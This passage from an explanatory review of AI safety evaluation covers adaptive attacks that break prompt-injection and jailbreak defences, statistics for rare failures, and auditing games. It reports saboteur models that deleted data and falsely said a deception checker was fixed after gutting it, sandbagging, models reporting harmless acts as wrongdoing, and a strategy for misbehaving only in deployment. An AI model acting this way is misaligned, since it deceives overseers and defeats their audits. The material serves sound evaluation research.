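The trained model is the version that did best in validation. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals, so some of the skill transfers, but far less than the 85% would suggest. Not all of the drop comes from unfamiliarity, because the rows also use different judges. A language model with the marking scheme judged the familiar goals, while programs written to detect each behaviour judged the unseen ones. Success on some unseen goals peaked before training ended, which suggests that the model had begun to specialise in the goals it was training on.

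### Twelve defences against an attacker who moves second

By 2019, image researchers had learned to distrust reported robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly refuted most papers that proposed a defence. Nasr and colleagues found that language model researchers had also tested their defences too weakly, using either a fixed list of known attacks or a generic search with a small budget. Some had also used known attacks to build the defence, so a good score might show only that the defence worked against familiar attacks.

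Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences and chose for each the attack they thought most likely to work. Some of the defences were against prompt injection. Others were against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden content. Six of the results were:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of earlier or fixed attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
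| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens inputs with a separate detector | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |
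| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input distracts a model from a secret task | near zero | every case tested |

In the third column, the figures for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from those defences' designers, and the others come from fixed attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran for comparison. The remaining six defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which retrain the model. They also succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, three detectors tested as protection for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

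The MELON defence depends partly on the attacker not knowing how it works. With Llama 3.3 as the protected model, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when it had the full description. An auditor who kept the design secret from the adversary would have overestimated MELON's robustness to attackers who know the design.

The fixed attack was most misleading on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, where it never succeeded but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Because the fixed attack's success rate was already zero, it also couldn't show whether a defence helped. The adaptive search's success rate dropped to 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, which is evidence that both defences made attacks harder on this model. Neither made it safe by the standard that a failure must never happen, and Nasr and colleagues expect that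 a larger budget would break these combinations of model and defence too.

Later tests also found that fixed attacks understate vulnerability, though not always by the same amount. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged over defences on a small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

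*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This works when a program can recognise the failure, as it can with a known secret. Such a filter would probably be harder to write for bad medical advice.

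Nasr and colleagues also left out defences in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios an injection can't change what such an agent does. In exchange for this security, the agent can't do tasks that require it to react to what it reads.

### Mislabelled pictures as probes

All these adversaries search for weak points in a finished model. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) instead planted probes before training. These probes, called canaries, are training pictures with deliberately wrong labels. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and replaced the labels of 500 training pictures (1%).

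To choose the pictures, they first trained a reference model on the correct labels. Let *m*(*x*) be the gap between the reference model's scores for the correct class and for the runner-up. They ranked pictures by

$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$$

which approximates the smallest gap that an attacker could produce by changing each pixel by at most ε. The pictures with the lowest scores became canaries, and the runner-up class became the new label. If the reference model thought that a certain cat looked a bit like a dog, the label changed from "cat" to "dog".

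They then trained a new model with adversarial training and checked which canaries it had learned to mislabel. For each of those, they searched for a small change to the picture (at most 8 brightness levels per pixel) that would restore the original label, and they found one for 91.10% of them. An ordinary attack with the same limit succeeded on only 36.82% of the test pictures that the model had classified correctly. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation misses systematic weaknesses.

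The two numbers measure different things, so the comparison is less alarming than it looks. The ordinary attack changes a right answer to a wrong one, while the canary attack restores the right answer on images that the experimenters taught the model to mislabel. If a canary shows a cat, the model has also trained on thousands of correctly labelled cats, so a small change to the image may be enough to make it answer "cat". The 91.10% also covers only the 67.4% of canaries that the model learned to mislabel, which means the attack recovered the right label for about 307 of the 500 canaries.

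Jung and Szyller's control experiments help to separate these effects. They matched each canary with a similar picture whose label they left alone. The model still mistook 119 of these 500 pictures for the runner-up class, and the attack restored the correct label for 118 of them (99.16%). So the weakness exists without mislabelling, which mainly increased the number of pictures on which the researchers could observe it. When they chose both the canaries and their wrong labels at random, the attack still recovered 80% of those the model had learned. That figure rests on only 15 pictures, but it suggests that careful selection explains just part of the high recovery rate.

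Recovery also depends on how firmly the model has memorised the wrong label. In another experiment, the recovery rate was 66% for canaries left out of training and 36% for canaries that appeared in it ten times, though the model's ordinary robust accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Because the recovery rate can change this much while robustness stays nearly the same, it can't be read as a failure rate.

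The audit shows that an average can hide a group of fragile pictures. Among the canaries the model had learned to mislabel, 61% returned to their original label with changes half the permitted size. Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change below a stated size alters the answer. For one such defence, the average certified size was 0.449 for ordinary pictures and 0.061 for canaries. The attack never succeeded within a certified limit, so the certificates held, but they covered much smaller changes for the canaries. These results describe a retrained model, and an auditor who wanted to examine the deployed one would still have to attack it directly.

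### What a report of the search has to record

A report that an adversary found few failures means little without an account of how it searched. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, under different conditions:

| Attacker | Attacker can read the target's reasoning | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | no | 150 | 0% |
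| Gemini 3.8 Flash | yes | 150 | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | no | 150 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | no | 320 | 34% |

Every row describes the same target, with its external safeguards switched off. An audit that stopped at the top row could have reported complete resistance. An audit report therefore has to state which attacker the auditors used, how many attempts it made and when it stopped. It also has to state what access the attacker had, since seeing the target's reasoning was enough to raise the number of successes from zero to eight.

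The success rate per attempt is a poor substitute for the success rate per scenario. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded when PromptGuard protected it. This is probably because the people who submitted most often in each case differed in skill or persistence, not because PromptGuard made the model weaker. For behaviour that must never happen, the report should give the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, along with the number of attempts.

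Auditors should record what the adversary knew about the defence and whether it could change its method. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of scenarios when it used a fixed library of strategies, and in 95% when it began with an empty library and added each new success. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the attacker knows the defence's rules and the auditors state in advance what each outcome would mean. The protocol also measures how much useful work the system can still do, which matters because a defence can pass by blocking nearly everything. With the Protect AI detector in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

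An audit needs a separate entry for the severity of the failures it finds. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for their attacks, such as getting an assistant to record someone's blood pressure while it was booking a tutor. A successful attack shows that the model follows planted instructions, but not that it would send a stranger the user's passwords, although an attacker might chain several harmless actions into a harmful one. For small changes to pictures, Jung and Szyller measure severity by the size of the smallest change that causes a failure. They keep severity separate from coverage because an audit may find a few very serious failures or many mild ones.

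Counting successful attacks can easily overstate coverage. Participants in the competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, but the challenge used a single pair of tasks, one for the user and one for the attacker. The report should give the number of different goals and situations the adversary tried, the number of distinct failures it found, and the goals it never properly tested. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker scored zero on some unseen goals because the automatically written prompts no longer matched what the detector was checking for. Those zeros aren't evidence that the target resisted attacks, because the attacks never took place.

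## Estimating risk when the search finds few failures or none

An adversarial search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it will occur in use. The attacker that succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios chose inputs that looked likely to work, so the 34% isn't the chance that an ordinary user will meet a failure. As Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and it can miss others by looking at the wrong kind of input. To estimate how often a system will fail, an auditor has to specify a distribution of inputs and sample from it, but when failures are rare, the sample may not contain any.

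### What a clean test proves

Suppose that each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The chance that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get an upper bound, find the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. No failures in 3,000 trials gives a bound of about 0.1%, because a system with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 less than one time in twenty. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail a million times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion trials without a failure.

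The rule also assumes that the judge catches every real failure. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*sn*), so a judge that catches one failure in five raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.5%. Finding a handful of failures gives little more information than finding none, so Redwood Research could conclude little from the difference between two misses and three on its test set.

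Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* asks how likely a deployment is to go wrong after a clean test. Let *q* be the probability that the model behaves acceptably at each step, and suppose that before testing, every value of *q* between 0 and 1 seems equally likely (a uniform prior). After *m* safe steps, Bayes' rule gives *q* the probability density (*m* + 1)*q*^*m*. The chance that *n* further steps are all safe is then

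$$\int_0^1 (m+1)\,q^m\,q^n\,dq = \frac{m+1}{m+n+1}$$

and the chance of at least one failure is the remainder, *n*/(*m* + *n* + 1). Under the same prior, the chance of at least *k* failures is roughly (*n*/(*m* + *n*))^*k*. After a million safe trials, this gives:

| Further trials | At least one failure | At least two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% |
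| 1,000,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Testing is therefore reassuring only if it is much larger than the deployment, which is never the case for a popular chatbot. Hubinger notes that the odds improve a lot if the system can survive a first failure, as the last column shows, but that doesn't help with behaviour that must not happen even once. He also calls the uniform prior conservative, because it treats a model that fails half the time as being as plausible as one that almost never fails. A more favourable prior gives a lower risk estimate, but it needs a justification that doesn't come from the test.

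Nearly the same formula applies to a model that misbehaves on purpose, if it can't tell training from deployment. Suppose its goal is to misbehave at least once in deployment, and developers will discard it if they catch it in training. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random, with a small probability 1 − *q* per step. With *m* steps in training and *n* in deployment, this strategy succeeds with probability *q*^*m*(1 − *q*^*n*), which is highest when *q*^*n* = *m*/(*m* + *n*). If such a model gets through training, it will misbehave at least once in deployment with probability *n*/(*m* + *n*).

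### The limits of reliability testing

Software engineers reached the same result decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. If the observer starts out with no relevant knowledge, the probability that it survives a further time *t* is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

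so there is a 50:50 chance that it will last as long again. For an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the program would first have to run a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. A classical calculation without a prior generally gives an answer within a factor of ten, so the choice of statistical method doesn't matter much.

A strong prior could make up for a short test, but nearly all the confidence in the result would then have to come from the prior. In one of their examples, engineers who want a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially have to believe the system will meet that target before they begin testing. The developer's record rarely justifies such a belief. If a method has produced *n* systems and all of them met the requirement, the estimated chance that the next one will meet it is (*n*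 + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the estimated chance that the eleventh system falls short is still one in twelve.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults seldom cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

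A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. This is a problem for adversarial training, because changing a neural network's parameters can alter its behaviour on any input, so failure-free results from before the change may no longer apply.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on how much evidence engineers can collect, and cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. But they wrote that once a test is large enough, doubts about the test equipment and the judge of the results matter more than the number of trials.

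### When deployment differs from the test

All these formulas assume that the test and the deployment draw inputs from the same distribution. If a share ε of deployment inputs is of a kind that the test never included, the model could fail on all of them, so the upper bound on its failure rate becomes about 3/*n* + ε. With three million trials without a failure and ε at 0.1%, the trials contribute 0.0001% to the bound and the untested inputs contribute 0.1%, so another ten million trials of the same sort would barely lower it.

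If the model can tell testing from deployment, ε may effectively be 1. Hubinger's examples include a model that checks its input for today's date and misbehaves only after its training has ended. It could pass a million tests and fail on its first day of use, and the 1% in the table above would be meaningless. Guaranteeing identical distributions would require leaving no difference the model could find, which is especially hard if the model is searching for one.

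### Replaying real conversations

Developers can narrow the gap by testing a new model on conversations that people had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Sample recent conversations at random, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
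2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a language model judge how often each known kind occurs.
4. After the release, apply the same judge to real traffic and compare the rates.

They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For some kinds of forbidden content, OpenAI also had a test made of prompts that had previously caused trouble. For those kinds, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the test 54%, which is close to chance. Hard prompts are useful for finding failures, but in this study they were a poor guide to whether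 failures were becoming more common.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. The worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could probably remove much of the problem.

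OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but notes that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. If a million replays turn up no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about three per million, by the rule of three. At that rate, a service with a billion daily requests would have 3,000 failures a day.

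Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. The main study excluded business and API traffic and conversations with attached files, and it replayed only one reply. But it avoided most of the cues that reveal a test, since GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tool responses. When this simulator had the original conversation, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network access, a third model did no better than chance at picking the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run.

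Outside auditors can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT. Estimates based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Extrapolating from near misses

To say anything about rarer failures without running billions of tests, auditors need more than a pass or a fail from each one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given prompt produces the failure its elicitation probability. Among prompts that the model refused, some may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and others 1 in a trillion, and the highest values indicate how close the test came to a failure. Their method extrapolates from these values:

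1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt in a test set of, for example, 1,000.
2. Convert each *p* to a score ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of its rarity (the top score counts as roughly one in 1,000, the next as two in 1,000, and so on).
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment.

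The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for many distributions log *S*(ψ) is close to *a*ψ + *b* at high scores, where *a* and *b* are constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log *p* for the worst prompt by roughly the same factor. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

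Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, were too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. To save computing power, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is lower than the probability of getting a harmful answer of any kind.

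They also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts succeeds, which can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to succeed. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion requests means a factor of a million. They also assumed that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

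They trace the errors to three sources. The ten highest scores are noisy, which usually pushes the forecast up. The true relationship may be curved, which can push the forecast either way. Finally, deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in 100,000 uses a clever jailbreak, a test set of 1,000 will almost certainly not include it, and a line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts can't predict how well the jailbreak works.

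### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Extrapolation requires the elicitation probability of each prompt, which takes many samples to measure when it is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how misleading a single answer can be. They sent 313 harmful requests to several models without trying to jailbreak them. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5 7B had the same rate on single answers but reached only 64% over 10,000, so the number of samples can change which model looks safer.

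Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which collects samples from a model that fails often and then corrects for the difference. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the real model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the probability that an unsafe version gives it. The method is:

1. Make the unsafe version by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which pushes it towards harmful answers.
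2. Draw *k* answers from the unsafe version, and have a judge set *h*(*y*) to 1 for each harmful answer and 0 for the rest.
3. Weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the real model was to write it, and take the average:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{Q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from the real model is then 1/2 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. About 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contribute to this estimate, whereas 500 answers from the real model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

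The unsafe version must still resemble the real model. If the added pattern is too strong, the real model would hardly ever write most of the harmful answers, and the estimate will depend on a few answers with unusually large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word choices, or let the unsafe version write only the beginning of the answer. They choose the settings automatically using a tenth of the prompts.

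Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The ordinary estimates used 10,000 samples per prompt, which is too few to check estimates of much lower probabilities. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates. So far, it has been tried only on single replies from models that don't reason before they answer.

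They used the method to measure how much the wording of a request matters, by testing 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewordings. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a very poor guide to how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

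Auditors who have estimates for many prompts can predict the worst case among new ones. If a share *F* of prompts falls below some danger level, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. Angell and colleagues fitted this on 30% of their reworded prompts and predicted the other 70% well. But they split the prompts at random, so most questions probably had rewordings in both sets. Predicting the response to entirely new questions would be harder.

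### Approaching the failure in stages

Importance sampling finds rare answers to a given prompt. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), the aim is to find rare prompts and still know how rare they are. An ordinary adversarial search loses this information as it moves towards prompts that work. Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, keeps it by splitting one rare event into several common ones. If *F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₘ are increasingly severe events and each includes the next, then

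$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m\mid F_{m-1})$$

In one experiment, the failure was an answer of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wastes computing power. The search went as follows:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 492 tokens.
2. Make small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, and keep only changes that leave the answer at or above 492 tokens. In the new set of 1,000, the longest tenth had at least 1,022 tokens.
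3. Repeat from there. The longest tenth of the next set had at least 2,243 tokens.
4. Repeat once more. In the final set, 23.3% of the answers reached 6,000 tokens.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. The search took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random tests would have produced about one such answer on average. The search needed only the model's replies, so it works on models whose weights are private.

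Eshra and colleagues also ran ordinary random tests in four cases, and the average estimates from the two methods agreed. They do not claim that their estimates are accurate for much rarer events. The prompts were nothing like real ones. The program turned random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using a small language model's vocabulary as a guide, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. When the researchers used a different model as the guide, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as a measure of how often users will see the failure.

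Like most adversarial searches, the method also needs a score that shows how close an input is to causing a failure. Answer length can serve as that score, but a model that copies passwords only when nobody is watching may give no sign that the search is getting closer.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum take a different approach and change the model so that Jones and colleagues' straight line fits it better. Each training step works like this:

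1. Split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment.
2. Use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the large set.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

Training a model only to make its failures easier to forecast can make it more dangerous, because a model that fails reliably is easy to forecast. The main experiment used a model instructed never to reveal a password. In one version, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. An added rule therefore blocks the training signal from any prompt's score unless the signal would lower that score.

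Training with this rule reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training to lower the risk reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely. The researchers had designed the task to make the original forecast fail, by including a few strong attacks that were usually missing from the test set. In a second task, where an agent had to avoid traps in a grid, training with the rule reduced the error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training by a factor of 15. Training with the rule did better only when the researchers also applied a statistical correction to both forecasts.

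The first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts ruined the model's replies. A later version, designed to change the model as little as possible, kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk. Their score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have improved its score by leaking the password a few words later. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, and the trained version leaked it in none.

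## Checking the audit against planted failures

The rule of three requires random samples from deployment, so auditors can't use it to bound the failure rate when an adversarial audit finds no failures. But they can measure how often their methods find planted flaws. One team plants a flaw in a model, and a second team audits the model without knowing what the flaw is. The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that the auditors find.

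### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. An audit that catches 80% of the flawed models and raises no false alarms will pass the 900 sound models and 20 flawed ones, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being flawed. An audit that catches only 13% of them, also with no false alarms, will pass 987 models, 87 of them flawed, so passing it lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to only about 9%.

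In general, let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the share of sound models that the audit flags by mistake. After a clean result, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{no flaw}\mid\text{clean})}=\frac{P(\text{flaw})}{P(\text{no flaw})}\times\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which flawed models pass the audit divided by the rate at which sound models pass. It is 0.2 for the audit that catches 80% of flaws and 0.87 for the one that catches 13%. If it were 1, a clean result would carry no information. An audit without false alarms would have to catch about 99% of flaws for a clean result to lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to 0.1%.

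False alarms weaken a positive result more than a clean one. If the 80% audit also flags a third of the sound models, passing it still lowers a model's chance of being flawed to about 3%. But only 80 of the 380 models it flags are flawed, and developers who repeatedly investigate flagged models that turn out to be sound may start to dismiss the warnings.

### A hidden goal, and agents that search for it

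Marks and colleagues proposed contests of this kind, called auditing games, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and teams of human researchers tried to work out what the goal was. Each person can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for a large sample.

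Anthropic therefore built auditing agents, language models that carry out parts of an audit on their own and can play the same game many times from the same starting point. Its investigator agent can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity. In one example, the internal readings suggested that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent tested this and confirmed it.

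The investigator solved the Marks game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If a model had a 10% chance of having a flaw, passing an audit with a 42% detection rate would lower that chance to about 6%.

Pooling the agents' findings helped less than it might have. If each agent had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one in a group of just four would succeed 43% of the time. Perhaps the agents often fixated on the same wrong ideas, or the process that combined their findings missed the right one. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, so their success rates may be lower on a game their designers had never seen.

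Another of Anthropic's agents writes tests for a behaviour that researchers describe to it. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The agent knew what to look for, so the 88% doesn't measure how often it would detect unknown flaws.

A third agent searches for flaws without a particular one in mind, by holding hundreds of conversations with a model at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the researchers planted the behaviours by giving models written instructions. The agents struggled with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion, and with ones that were hard to trigger.

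Ten planted behaviours are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. With seven successes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. A clean audit would lower a 10% chance of a flaw to 6.7% if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and to 0.8% if it were at the top.

### How Petri builds and scores a scenario

Anthropic's later audits use Petri, a tool that it released to the public in October 2025. As Anthropic describes it, an audit with Petri works like this:

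1. A researcher writes a short description of a situation to test, called a seed instruction. It might put the model in charge of a fictional company's email, to see whether it will blackmail someone to protect its own goals.
2. A language model acting as the auditor plans the scenario. It writes the target model's instructions, plays the user, and invents software tools and the results they return.
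3. The auditor adjusts to what the target does. It can rewind the conversation to try a different approach, or write the first words of the target's reply and let the target continue.
4. Another language model, the judge, scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and flattery. People then read the most worrying transcripts.

Petri's first release came with a pilot study of 14 models and 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic considered too few to cover many unusual cases. Petri's scores, like those from other adversarial searches, don't show how often a model will misbehave in use.

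The invented stories can themselves influence the results. In some scenarios, the target found evidence of wrongdoing in a company's files and could report it. Some models tried to report companies even when the acts were harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. A model that does this in a test might behave differently in a real office, where the evidence isn't arranged into a story.

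### Three saboteurs that didn't hide

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's audits would catch a model trying to sabotage the company. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal code. They instructed it to sabotage Anthropic's work, recorded its responses, and trained models on those responses to do the same without the instruction. They made three saboteurs this way, and also trained one of them on invented documents that described its sabotage and gave a motive for it. Two benign models served as controls.

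The saboteurs deleted data, broke code and gave unhelpful answers, mostly when working for Anthropic. In one scenario, an engineer asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that checked AI outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur stopped the crashes by deleting the list of things to check for, then reported that the program was fixed.

Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who normally reviews Anthropic's audits then had two hours to judge the five models and classified all of them correctly. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

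Without the researcher, the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. The judge gave high scores to individual transcripts in which the other two committed sabotage or even stated their intentions. But the benign models also misbehaved in scattered ways, so the two saboteurs' average scores didn't stand out, and the automatic summary omitted the incriminating transcripts. The researcher found those transcripts by reading the ones with the highest scores. If a failure must not happen even once, auditors should look at the worst transcripts before the average score.

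The main limitation is that nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide from an audit. In one transcript, a user pressed a saboteur to release an AI model without authorisation. The saboteur wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic and that the request might be a test, and then it refused. Only the reasoning revealed the goal, so a model that left its goal out of its reasoning would have looked loyal.

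Three successes are also too few to estimate the detection rate well, even for saboteurs as open as these. An audit that catches only 37% of them would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

### Models that hide what they can do

Auditors did much worse against models built to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe an auditing game they ran at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A sandbagging model conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous knowledge.

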